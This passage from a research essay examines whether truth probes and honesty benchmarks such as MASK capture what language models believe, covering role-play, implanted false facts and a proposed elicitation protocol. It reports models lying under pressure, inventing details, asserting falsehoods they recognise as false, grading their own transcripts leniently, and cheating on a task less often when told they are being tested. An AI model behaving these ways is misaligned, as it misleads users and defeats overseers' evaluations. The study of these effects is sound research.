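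The readings of a probe trained at the start of a conversation can also drift without any false claims or persuasion. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on models' first answers to trivia questions and kept it fixed afterward. When Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong answer and the user simply asked again, the probe's average probability of correctness rose by 0.38 for answers that stayed wrong. The rise was about as large when the model repeated its first answer word for word. When the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, the probability rose by 0.64. In this model, the probe evidently followed whichever answer the model settled on.

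Tran's result also shows that a probe experiment can mislead if the probe is scored on questions from its own training set. With that scoring, the rise for persistent errors appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On new questions, the rise remained in Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and, more weakly, in Llama-3-8B (0.20), but not in four other models. Lampinen and colleagues tested on questions left out of training, so their reversals don't have this particular weakness.

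Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role-play, meaning that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing at that moment. The two-sided argument is their best evidence, and the weak effect of stories and the similarity between replayed and live conversations also fit this interpretation. Role-play doesn't completely rule out a change of belief, because a belief could belong to a persona and change with it. But if they are right, a conversation about chakras is unlikely to give the model a new view that would survive a change of role.

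However, simply assigning a role does not always have this effect. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained still ranked true answers well above false ones when a system prompt gave a model a role such as a flat-earther. Its AUROC never fell below 0.90 in the three models they tested, including Gemma 3 27B. Each test had only one turn, and the probe read a different token, so these results don't directly contradict the reversals over long conversations.

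## Does playing a role change what a model treats as true?

Lampinen and colleagues attribute their reversed probe readings to role-play. In another experiment, probe readings hardly changed when models were given the roles of historical figures such as Charles Darwin.

### The role-play account

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) point out that the system prompt usually describes a helpful assistant, so the model continues with what such an assistant would say. Later turns extend or replace that description, and a user can lead the model into a different role without intending to.

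Many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and the model doesn't choose one at the start and keep to it. Each further line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre and illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one unless it can write itself a hidden note. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

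Shanahan and colleagues attribute beliefs to the character a model plays, not to the model. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it tells a user that France are the champions. They would say it is playing a well-informed person from 2018 who believes this. They also suggest a way to tell kinds of falsehood apart. If the model is making things up, its answer will vary widely when the user regenerates it, while a character's honest mistake will stay much the same. A deceptive character's answer may be stable within one conversation, but it should change with what the listener already knows.

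This account was about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues were unsure how well it would apply after further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to trained assistants, proposing that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. As an example of how human this character can be, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie.

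It is unclear what a truth probe should find if this account is correct. A model playing Darwin might keep its modern knowledge and use it to work out what Darwin would say. A probe should then still give a low score to the claim that light is carried by the aether, a substance Victorian physicists believed in. Alternatively, what the model represents as true might depend on the character, in which case the score should rise. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally.

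Researchers have cited role-play to explain both readings that reversed and readings that barely moved, so neither result strongly supports the role-play explanation. The explanation also suggests, more specifically, that any change should appear when the model takes up a role and disappear when it drops the role. The two-sided argument about consciousness fits this prediction, since the readings reversed with each speaker.

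### How deep is a belief?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests of how deeply a model believes a false fact that researchers have given it. One of their facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The tests cover three properties:

- Generality: the model uses the fact where it matters only indirectly, for example when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates what bakeries spend on maintenance.
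- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when a prompt tells it to reason from first principles, when it has to find errors in a text that assumes the fact, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- Internal representation: the model's activations for the false fact resemble those for true statements.

In one study, researchers gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by writing a persuasive system prompt, editing the weights directly, or training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted. Direct editing performed poorly throughout. The prompted and document-trained models both used most of the facts in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted model often gave up its claim, while the document-trained model usually kept to it unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge.

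An ordinary truth probe did not detect this difference. Whether a falsehood was implanted by prompting or by training, the probe usually classed the false version of the fact as true and the true version as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model, searching for any direction in its activations that would separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements, including on topics the probes had not been trained on. These probes detected the prompted falsehoods and most of the trained ones, but missed the most plausible trained ones.

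A persuasive prompt can therefore reverse the output of an ordinary truth probe even when the model will soon abandon the claim. By this standard, the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found do not establish that a model's beliefs changed.

The robustness test has a weakness, though, because it partly measures how much evidence the model has received. A model that has read one system prompt has less reason to maintain a strange claim than one trained on 40,000 documents. A model can also use a belief in one task and reject it in another. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

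### Fifteen historical roles

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) adapted these tests to role-play. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they had a model write 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They also collected 120 false statements that the person would have rejected, on similar topics. If playing Darwin makes a probe score his beliefs as more true, the scores for falsehoods he would have believed should rise relative to the scores for those he would have rejected.

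They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B and created each role in four ways:

- In-context examples: up to 32 biographical question-and-answer pairs, of the kind that Berczi and colleagues used to evoke Hitler.
- System prompt: a description of the person's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Persona fine-tuning: training on 300 answers written in character.
- Open character training: a longer procedure in which the model learns to prefer in-character answers and then trains on descriptions of itself as the character.

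Llama answered questions about its identity in character 100% of the time with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning. In-context examples were less effective, producing in-character answers 10.4% of the time after six examples, 25.1% after ten and 50.4% after 32. These figures are averages, and the rate was 80 to 100% for some famous people and 0% for obscure ones. The gradual rise is compatible with the steep one that Berczi and colleagues found for Hitler, since averaging steep curves that rise at different numbers of examples produces a gradual curve.

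To see whether a role affected the probe, the researchers compared how far it moved the scores of the two kinds of falsehood:

gap = change for falsehoods the person believed − change for falsehoods the person rejected

The table gives the gap for each method and the percentage of the person's false beliefs that Llama defended when challenged. The Llama gaps are in log-odds, and the Qwen gaps are on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

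| Method | Gap, Llama | Gap, Qwen | False beliefs defended, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 in-context examples | 0.46 | 0.033 | below 14.2% |
| System prompt | 0.86 | 0.033 | below 14.2% |
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.089 | 14.2% |
| Open character training | 0.56 | 0.050 | 62.3% |

The gaps were positive for every method, but a gap can be positive even when the falsehoods the person believed move towards "false". In readings from layer 30 of Llama, 32 examples lowered the score of those falsehoods by 0.50 and the score of the falsehoods the person rejected by 1.38, which gave a gap of 0.88.

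Persona fine-tuning raised the score of falsehoods the person believed by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1. The starting score may have been that high because historical errors tend to sound plausible. Statements from the same period that are still considered true scored 0.86.

### Did the examples work through the persona?

Sturgeon and colleagues compared the 32 biographical examples with neutral facts of the same length and with biographical facts taken from the other characters. In Llama, the gap was 0.88 with the matching biography, 0.67 with the mixed biographies and about 0.35 with neutral facts, so most of the gap didn't depend on the biography matching the character. The gap also didn't grow as Llama answered in character more often. It was already 0.88 after ten examples, when Llama answered in character half as often as it did after 32.

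The researchers trained the probe on plain sentences and applied it to chats. In layers 24 to 30, it did no better than chance at ranking true statements in chats above false ones, but in layer 56 it did so with an AUROC of 0.92. The figures in these comparisons match those for layer 30, so the comparisons are weak evidence in either direction.

The probe worked well in Qwen with the chat format, where the gap was 1.18 log-odds with the matching biography and slightly negative with the mixed ones. But with neutral facts in place of a biography, the gap was −0.16 for text copied from Wikipedia and −2.24 for similar text written by a GPT model. The choice of neutral text made more difference than the biography did. The experiment supports the conclusion that in-context examples caused no large shift towards "true", but it can't show how much of the small shift came from the persona.

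### Would the model defend Darwin's beliefs?

To challenge the model, the researchers put one of the person's false beliefs into the model's own turn and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended the claim 14.2% of the time. When a later question depended on the claim, Llama reasoned from it 34.5% of the time.

A model might retract a claim because the character would. The prompt for Darwin, for example, describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. But the same fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true statements the person would have accepted, so modesty can't explain why they defended so few of the false ones. They defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods the person would have rejected. Playing the role therefore made the models somewhat more likely to defend the person's errors, but they still defended facts much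 more often. The models also often retracted a claim while continuing to speak as the character.

The models defended statements with higher probe scores more often, from about 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below average to 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. But the correlation was only 0.21, so a probe score is a poor guide to whether a model will defend a particular statement.

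Open character training had a much stronger effect on behaviour. Llama defended 62.3% of the person's false beliefs and reasoned from 70.1% of them. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The gap between the two kinds of falsehood at layer 56 was 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, when measured with a probe retrained on the new model. The original probe measured a gap of only 0.04 because the truth direction had rotated during training.

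Sturgeon and colleagues compared these roles with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions. The probe's scores for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28. This shows that the probe can detect a larger shift than persona fine-tuning produced.

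The difference doesn't seem to be due to the amount of training. Training Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace produced a shift of 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the same amount of bad medical advice. The 0.44 differs from the 0.28 in the main experiment, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The misaligned Llama defended 56% of false statements and reasoned from 82%. Both rates were high in every category, including ordinary facts, where its probe scores had barely changed. It defended true statements only 35% of the time, so it was not simply more likely to defend statements in general. The fact that it defended a false statement is poor evidence that it represented that statement as true.

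### Why did other probe readings reverse?

The historical roles barely changed the probe readings, while the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues used reversed them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) complicate this pattern in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They gave Qwen3-8B a false fact in its system prompt and used a refinement of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words appeared much more often than with an empty prompt, so the model still represented the fact as false.

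The researchers then trained the model on documents about roughly a thousand other false facts, stating each fact in the prompt before its document. After this training, the model processed a new false fact in its prompt much as it processed true ones. But when a user pushed back, it stuck to the fact less often than a model trained on documents about that fact.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues, prompting | Sturgeon and colleagues, prompt or examples | Sutradhar and Roger, before training |
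|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Context | Conversation asserting the claims | Persuasive prompt asserting the fact | Description or biography of a person | Prompt stating the fact |
| Position of the reading | The yes/no answer, in the model's turn | The end of an answer, in the model's turn | The end of a statement, in the user's turn | Each token of a reply |
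| Method | Probe trained on yes/no questions, including opposite day | Probe trained on multiple-choice questions in chat format | Probe trained on plain statements | Count of words such as "false" |
| Result | Reversed on the topic discussed | Reversed, except for the most implausible facts | Small shift | Still registered as false |

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because the same Llama model gave reversed readings in one experiment and nearly stable ones in another. It also doesn't seem to matter much whose turn contains the statement, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's turn, as Slocum and colleagues had done.

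The most likely explanation is that the contexts differed in whether they asserted the claims being tested. The chakras conversation was full of claims about chakras, and only the readings for that topic reversed. Darwin's biography doesn't mention the aether, so the model had to infer what he would have thought of it. The historical falsehoods were therefore like the general facts in Lampinen's experiment, which the context did not assert either and which stayed stable. This would also explain why assigning a role such as a flat-earther did not reverse von Klinski and colleagues' probe.

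Sutradhar and Roger's result counts against this explanation, because their prompt did state the false fact. But their model was small, and Lampinen and colleagues found little change in the smallest Gemma model. The two experiments also used different measures, and a count of words like "false" could stay high if the model was only considering whether the claim might be wrong.

Where the reading is taken may matter too. Both experiments with reversed readings took them at an answer to a question, not at a statement in the user's turn, and the activation there can reflect whether the answer fits the conversation. The probes were also trained on different material, and Poulis and colleagues showed how much a truth direction can depend on such details.

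### An experiment to decide between the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying one difference at a time on the same claims. They would use Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and pair each of Darwin's false beliefs with its modern correction, so that a reversal would be visible. Each model would see the claims after four contexts of equal length:

1. A biography that evokes Darwin without mentioning the claims.
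2. A conversation in which the model, as Darwin, asserts half of the claims.
3. A document from the user containing the same assertions.
4. Neutral filler.

The researchers would read the activations at the end of a statement in the user's turn, at the end of the same statement in the model's turn, and at a yes/no answer. They would apply two probes at each position, one trained on plain statements and one trained on questions that include opposite day. They would leave half of the claims unasserted to test whether any change spreads to the rest of Darwin's worldview.

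| If the conflict is due to | The readings should reverse |
|---|---|
| The model | In Gemma but not in Llama, under otherwise identical conditions |
| Assertion of the claims | For the asserted half, after both the conversation and the document |
| Playing the role | After the biography and the conversation, for both halves of the claims |
| The position of the reading | At the yes/no answer but not at the end of a statement |
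| The training of the probe | With one probe but not the other, on the same activations |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, if the readings reversed only for the half of the claims that the model asserted, and only after the conversation, the reversal would depend on the model making the claims in its own voice. A final message could then end the role. If the readings returned to normal, that would support the role-play explanation, although they would also return to normal if the model had treated the message as a correction.

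The experiment would still need a test of belief. The researchers could copy each conversation and add a task that depends on the claim, such as designing an instrument to detect the aether. They could then push the model's activations towards "true" or "false" before it starts its answer and see whether the design changes.

### What would count as an internal belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. Accuracy means that the representation matches the facts on subjects where the model should be accurate. Coherence means that it is consistent across rephrasings, negations and combinations of statements. Uniformity means that the same method of reading it works across subjects. Use means that the model relies on it to produce text in the way a person relies on a belief.

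Both probes do fairly well on accuracy, since they separate true from false statements about ordinary facts. Accuracy is harder to establish for the topics with the largest changes, because the right answers about consciousness are disputed, and after a long conversation about chakras we can no longer assume the model's beliefs about them are true.

Neither study tested whether the readings for a claim, its negation and its consequences were coherent, though Lampinen and colleagues partly checked this by using paired questions with opposite answers. This matters because the accuracy of earlier probes that Herrmann and Levinstein examined fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated sentences.

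The reversed readings raise a problem for uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model stores truth along one line but flips the direction for some subjects, it is using a different code for those subjects. Gemma might therefore still represent the correct facts about chakras, with the signs reversed. But the probe would give the same readings if the model used one code for everything and had come to believe falsehoods about chakras, so the probe alone can't show which is happening.

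The criterion of use could distinguish them, but it is the one on which both studies have the weakest evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it choose the newspaper, it was using that representation. The conversation experiments took their main readings at a point too late to influence the answer. In the historical experiment, the probe scores only weakly predicted which claims a model would defend, and the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the defence changed.

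Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief has to be within a conversation, since a model should change some beliefs when it learns something new. But the readings in the two-sided argument changed too often to look like learning, and they could count as beliefs only if they belonged to the two characters. The historical roles are weaker evidence of beliefs, even of beliefs that belong to the character. A model prompted to be Darwin answered as Darwin whenever it was asked who it was, but it usually gave up his errors at the first objection.

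## How should an elicitation protocol control for context?

Honesty tests often compare a model's statements with a belief measured in another conversation. These tests can misclassify a change of belief as a lie, as the case of Gemini and Qwen suggests.

In that case, described in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Gemini was hard to talk out of the role when the system prompt simply stated that it was Qwen, but not when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or assigned an obviously fictional character. A model that was only following instructions should have kept up the role equally firmly under all these prompts, so the researchers favour a change of belief as the explanation. But an experimenter who compared either kind of conversation with a fresh one would have found the same contradiction about the model's name, and could have labelled both answers as lies.

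### How MASK separates beliefs from statements

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used honesty test based on this two-context design. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer. Separately, the test uses neutral prompts to elicit the model's answer three times, then adds two indirect questions for yes/no propositions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. If they disagree, the test treats the model as having "no belief" about the proposition, so its statement under pressure can't count as a lie.

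*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies the benchmark to many models, describes a model's neutral answers as its "true knowledge". Ren and colleagues claim less, defining a belief as the answer a model gives without pressure, provided it is consistent with the model's answers to related questions.

MASK also tried to stop its pressure prompts from changing beliefs, by excluding prompts that claim new evidence or present a well-researched thesis. This rule is sensible, but "You are Qwen" would pass it because it offers no evidence. A follow-up test is more informative. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, the researchers removed the pressure and asked it, in the same conversation, whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as lies. In a similar test in the Google DeepMind critique,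 Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told that it could stop roleplaying. MASK's prompts therefore seem to change beliefs less than the Qwen prompt did. But the follow-up also changes the context, so a belief that belonged only to the role would disappear at the same time.

One of MASK's six categories has no belief questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the system prompt supplies the facts, so there is supposedly nothing to elicit. In one example, the model plays a Secret Service agent, and the president asks about a possible breach at a facility under the White House. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as a novelist might. A belief question should have tested whether it believed the facts in the prompt. When critics asked Gemini who would write such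 prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

The scoring has two weaknesses that matter for any similar protocol. First, MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples on which the model lies, so a model gets credit for having no consistent belief. Suppose two models each lie on 40% of the propositions about which they have a belief. If the first has a belief about 75% of the propositions and the second about 50%, the first scores 70% and the second 80%. Ren and colleagues also calculate rates that leave out the cases with no belief, and a report should include both. Second, each example tests only one proposition, so it can miss other false statements in the reply. In a scenario about rodents in a church, a model admitted the tested proposition, that the staff knew about the rodents, but invented a pest-control company and claimed that the rodents stayed well away from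 the sanctuary. MASK labelled the reply honest.

Anthropic still used MASK in September 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 contradicted its elicited beliefs more often than the other Claude models released since April. When a system prompt steered it that way, it would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. According to the card, the model recognised in its written reasoning in those conversations that the claim was false, and judged the request "low-harm". This reasoning comes from the same context as the statement, so we don't have to assume that the belief carried over from the context where it was elicited. It supports the view that the model's report changed rather than its belief in the cases described, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, and the card doesn't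 give the number of cases.

### Ten steps

A protocol for measuring context effects needs more controls than an honesty benchmark because it has to measure both the size and the kind of each change.

| Step | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask each question in a fresh context | Influence from earlier questions, saved notes or a changed system prompt |
| 2. Ask it again many times | Mistaking random variation for a change |
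| 3. Replace the target text with neutral filler | Attributing an effect of length or format to the content |
| 4. Randomise the order of questions that share a conversation | Confusing carryover or backfire with the effect of the text |
| 5. Swap the answer labels and their positions | Mistaking a preference for a letter or a place in the list for an opinion |
| 6. Rephrase the question and define its terms | Mistaking a change of interpretation for a change of belief |
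| 7. Vary the source of a claim and the audience for the answer | Mistaking deference or tact for a response to evidence |
| 8. Challenge the answer, and set a task that depends on it | Mistaking a repeated statement for a belief that the model uses |
| 9. Test any truth probe inside the context where it will be used | Mistaking a change in what the probe measures for a change of belief |
| 10. Check for saturation | Missing a change in confidence, or overinterpreting a flipped answer |

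The first five steps measure the size of the effect, and the next four help identify what changed. Researchers should check for saturation in a pilot before running the rest.

### Noise, filler and format

Three repetitions are too few to measure noise. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give three identical answers in a row about 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), so MASK's three neutral questions can't reliably distinguish it from a model that always gives the same answer. The indirect questions help, but only for yes/no propositions.

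A protocol should also elicit the statement under pressure more than once. Inspect Evals' *MASK* documents a public implementation of the benchmark that, by default, asks three belief questions and elicits one pressured statement. Users can request more pressured statements, but the software then records a lie if any of them is a lie. With five statements, a model that misstates its belief 10% of the time would be labeled as lying 41% of the time. It is better to record how often the model gives each answer in each context.

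Regression to the mean can also look like an effect of context. Geng and colleagues count a change in a 0-to-100 rating as positive when it moves towards the side opposite the model's first rating. Suppose a model answers 40 half of the time and 60 the other half, whatever it has read. Whichever rating it gives first, its second will average 50, so it will appear to shift 10 points towards the other side even though the text had no effect. To avoid this, researchers can use one set of fresh runs to decide which side the model starts on and another set to measure the change. The problem is worst near the middle of the scale, and it can't explain shifts as large as the 55 points that Grok's ratings moved after it read some conservative books.

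Filler should match the target text in length, number of turns and who is speaking. The protocol should use more than one filler text, because supposedly neutral texts can have quite different effects, as the experiments with historical roles showed. It should also include a control text that discusses the same topic without taking a side. If this text moves the answers as much as the target text does, the change came from the topic rather than the argument.

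Giving every question its own copy of the conversation makes Step 4 unnecessary, and is the better design whenever it is feasible. When questions have to share a conversation, as when the researcher is imitating a survey, the answers to whichever question came first can serve as a check because no other question preceded them.

Swapping which letter means yes can reveal that an effect isn't real. In Kang's audit, one result changed sign with the swap. Researchers should therefore report the results for each labelling as well as their average.

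More elaborate answer formats may not solve the problem. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes three attempts to get a small Gemini model to spread its probability over a set of candidates. The first asked the model to list the candidates itself. The second supplied the list, in case the model had trouble remembering it. The third attached each probability to a candidate's name to keep the model from mixing up positions. The answers still depended so much on presentation that the researchers left the probabilities out of their later analysis of belief quality. They stopped after three attempts because of a stopping rule they had set in advance. Such a rule is worth copying, since a researcher who keeps trying formats will eventually find one that gives the expected result.

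### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a long essay in favour of rent control affects a model's answers to 100 yes/no questions about housing policy, where "yes" always agrees with the essay. The researcher asks each question 20 times in a fresh context, 20 times after neutral filler and 20 times after the essay, which gives 2,000 answers per condition.

| Context | Share of "yes" |
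|---|---|
| Fresh | 30% |
| Neutral filler | 36% |
| Essay | 58% |

The share was 28 points higher after the essay than in a fresh context, but filler with no argument in it raised the share by 6 points. The filler and the essay have the same length and format, so only the remaining 22 points (58 − 36) can be due to what the essay says. The 28-point figure measures how much the answers a user gets would change if the user pasted in the essay. It would be wrong to cite it as the effect of the essay's argument.

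A simple confidence interval treats all the answers as independent:

22 ± 1.96 × √[(0.58 × 0.42 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 2,000] = 22 ± 3.0 points

Multiplying the square root, which is a proportion, by 100 converts it to points. This interval is too narrow for conclusions about housing questions in general. Twenty answers to one question provide a good estimate for that question but little evidence about others. The essay might shift answers about rent caps by 60 points and leave answers about planning permission unchanged.

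The correct method is to calculate the difference between essay and filler for each question, and then use the variation among the 100 differences. For n questions with m runs each, the interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √[(τ² + σ² / m) / n]

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect from question to question, and σ² is the random variance of the difference between one answer after the essay and one after the filler. Suppose that τ is 0.30 (30 points) and σ² is 0.30. The result is then 22 ± 6.4 points, or roughly 16 to 28. The table shows how the interval would change with other designs.

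| Questions | Runs of each question | Answers per context | Effect of content, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 22 ± 6.4 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 22 ± 5.9 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 22 ± 3.8 |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 22 ± 3.2 |

Ten times as many runs hardly narrow the interval, because extra runs reduce only σ²/m, which is already small compared with τ². Even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at ±5.9. Spreading the original 2,000 answers over 400 questions narrows it to ±3.8 without adding runs, though someone has to write the extra questions, and rewordings of the same question don't count as separate ones.

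If the researcher cares only about these particular 100 questions, the variation between questions doesn't matter and the interval is ±2.4. In either case, the interval applies only to this essay and this filler. A claim about essays in general would need a sample of essays, and the number of essays would limit the precision in the same way. Anthropic's 95% interval for its MASK results uses the number of prompts, 904, as the sample size.

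### Finding out what changed

Once the effect of the content is clear, the researcher can look for its cause by copying the conversation up to the end of the target text and adding a different test to each copy. The researcher also has to run every test after the filler, since a rewording or an objection can change answers by itself.

Rephrasing works best when the new wording rules out a specific misreading. To test whether Gemini found the "You are Qwen" prompt plausible, the critics of deception tests asked whether "you" would be likely to encounter it. Gemini tended to take "you" to mean any AI assistant, so they changed the question to refer specifically to the model being asked. Most of the models they tested still called the prompt plausible more often than not, so the ambiguity didn't explain the original answers. Adding a definition can also cause problems if it supplies information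 the model lacked, so it should clarify the terms without hinting at the answer.

A model's answer should depend on the source of a claim if some sources are more reliable than others, but it should not depend on the audience, which gives the model no evidence about a fact. The private-grader test varied the audience. When researchers vary the source, they should keep the rest of the sentence the same. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that the wording of a claim affects whether a model agrees with it, and that tentative phrasing and reports of what someone believes were especially unconvincing. Replacing "The textbook states that" with "I think, but I'm not sure, that" therefore changes both the source and how tentative the claim sounds.

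Anthropic uses a version of this design to test for favouritism. Claude grades a transcript of bad behaviour after being told either that Claude produced it or that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told that Claude produced the transcript. The transcript is identical in both conditions, so researchers can attribute even this small difference to the stated author.

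To challenge the new belief, researchers can use the tests of belief depth described earlier. They should also challenge some of the model's ordinary true beliefs. If the model gives up half of those when a user asks "Are you sure?", giving up the new belief at the same rate doesn't show that the model only reported the belief without holding it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* says that questioning a model in the same context is often enough to find out what it believes there, if its answers are consistent across rephrasings. The exception is a model that is keeping up a lie, since it may also lie to the questioner.

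A task can then provide better evidence than more questions. In an ordinary chat, a model acts only by making statements, so its actions can't expose a false statement as a person's can. A model that books flights or writes code does act in other ways, but its choices may reflect its goal rather than its belief. The task should therefore set the goal and make the action that achieves it depend on the disputed fact. To test whether Gemini thinks it is Qwen, for example, a researcher could ask it to write a program that calls the model it is running on, then check which company's service the program contacts.

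Truth probes need the most caution. At a minimum, a probe should separate true from false statements it wasn't trained on, in the same context and at the same token position where researchers will use it. But researchers can run this check only on facts the conversation didn't touch, because they no longer know what the model treats as true on the conversation's topic. In the chakras conversation, a probe that worked on general facts gave reversed readings on the topic. A validated probe can therefore support the other tests but can't replace them.

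Saturation, where a model gives the same answer in every run, limits all of these comparisons. If a model gives the same answer in 20 runs out of 20, its true rate of giving another answer could still be as high as 14%. When token probabilities are available, researchers can use log-odds to detect changes that don't appear in the replies. Otherwise they can add harder questions, but models change their answers more on questions where their answers already vary, so the result will apply only to questions of that kind.

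### Reading the results together

No single test identifies the kind of change, but some combinations of results fit one reading much better than the others.

| Pattern of results | Reading it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Filler moves the answer as much as the target text does | None of the three; an effect of length or format | Filler that was not really neutral |
| The change appears under only one labelling of the answers | None of the three; an effect of the labels | Saturation that hides the change under the other labelling |
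| The change disappears when the question defines its terms | Interpretation | A definition that gave the model new information |
| The change survives rewording but disappears with a different audience, and tasks follow the original answer | Report | A new instruction that the model treats as a correction |
| The model's reasoning calls the claim false, but its reply asserts it | Report | Reasoning that doesn't reflect what produced the reply |
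| The change survives rewording, different audiences and a challenge, and tasks follow the new answer | Belief | A role that the model keeps up consistently |
| The change survives rewording and different audiences, but the model drops it when challenged | Belief, if the model drops its ordinary beliefs as easily; otherwise unclear | A habit of agreeing with whoever spoke last |
| The stated answer stays the same, but tasks follow the target text | Unclear | A saturated answer, or a model that takes the text as instructions for the task |

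The moon-landing replies from Mythos 5.1 fit the pattern in which the reasoning and the reply conflict. Gemini's claim to be Qwen usually survived challenges, which fits the pattern for belief, but the program-writing task would be a stricter test. The main alternative, that the model is consistently playing a role, is hard to rule out with any behavioural test. If the model answers, argues and acts as if a claim were true throughout a conversation, the difference between a role and a belief may have no practical consequences until something ends the role.

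Several patterns can also occur together. In the rent-control example, 8 points of the 22-point effect might disappear when the question defines "affordable", while the other 14 remain in every test. Reporting the two parts separately is more accurate than choosing one interpretation for the whole effect.

### Isn't a fresh context also a context?

The obvious objection to this protocol is that a model's answers in a fresh context aren't necessarily better evidence of what it believes than its answers in other contexts. Even a fresh context either has a system prompt or lacks one, and either could affect the answer. A factual question with nothing before it is also unusual in real use, and a model may recognise it as a test.

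Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs of this in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge looked for evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. These figures don't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema notes.

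One added sentence can have a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" was added. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two models was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. According to peralice, the results are tentative. They also concern cheating on one task, so questions about facts may be much less sensitive. Still, they show that two reasonable baselines can give quite different comparisons between models.

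The objection weakens some claims more than others. To claim that an essay raised agreement by 22 points compared with filler, researchers need the two conditions to differ only in content, and neither has to reveal the model's real belief. An honesty test relies on the baseline being the model's belief and on that belief persisting under pressure, so it also needs checks inside the second context. In both cases, researchers should publish the exact text of the baseline and repeat part of the experiment with a few reasonable variants, such as with and without a standard system prompt.

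### One baseline or many contexts

The alternative to a single baseline is to sample contexts from real use and report how the answer varies among them. If w is the share of use that a context c represents, the average probability of an answer is

p̄(y | x) = Σ w(c) · p(y | x, c)

A protocol should report the spread of results across contexts along with the average. Suppose two medical assistants each give the correct answer about a drug 90% of the time. One is equally accurate in every kind of conversation, while the other is always right in nine kinds and always wrong in the tenth, in which the user has already described taking the drug. The second could be much more dangerous, but you couldn't tell that from the average alone.

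| | One fresh baseline | A distribution over realistic contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers needed for 100 questions with 20 runs each | 2,000 | 100,000 for 50 contexts |
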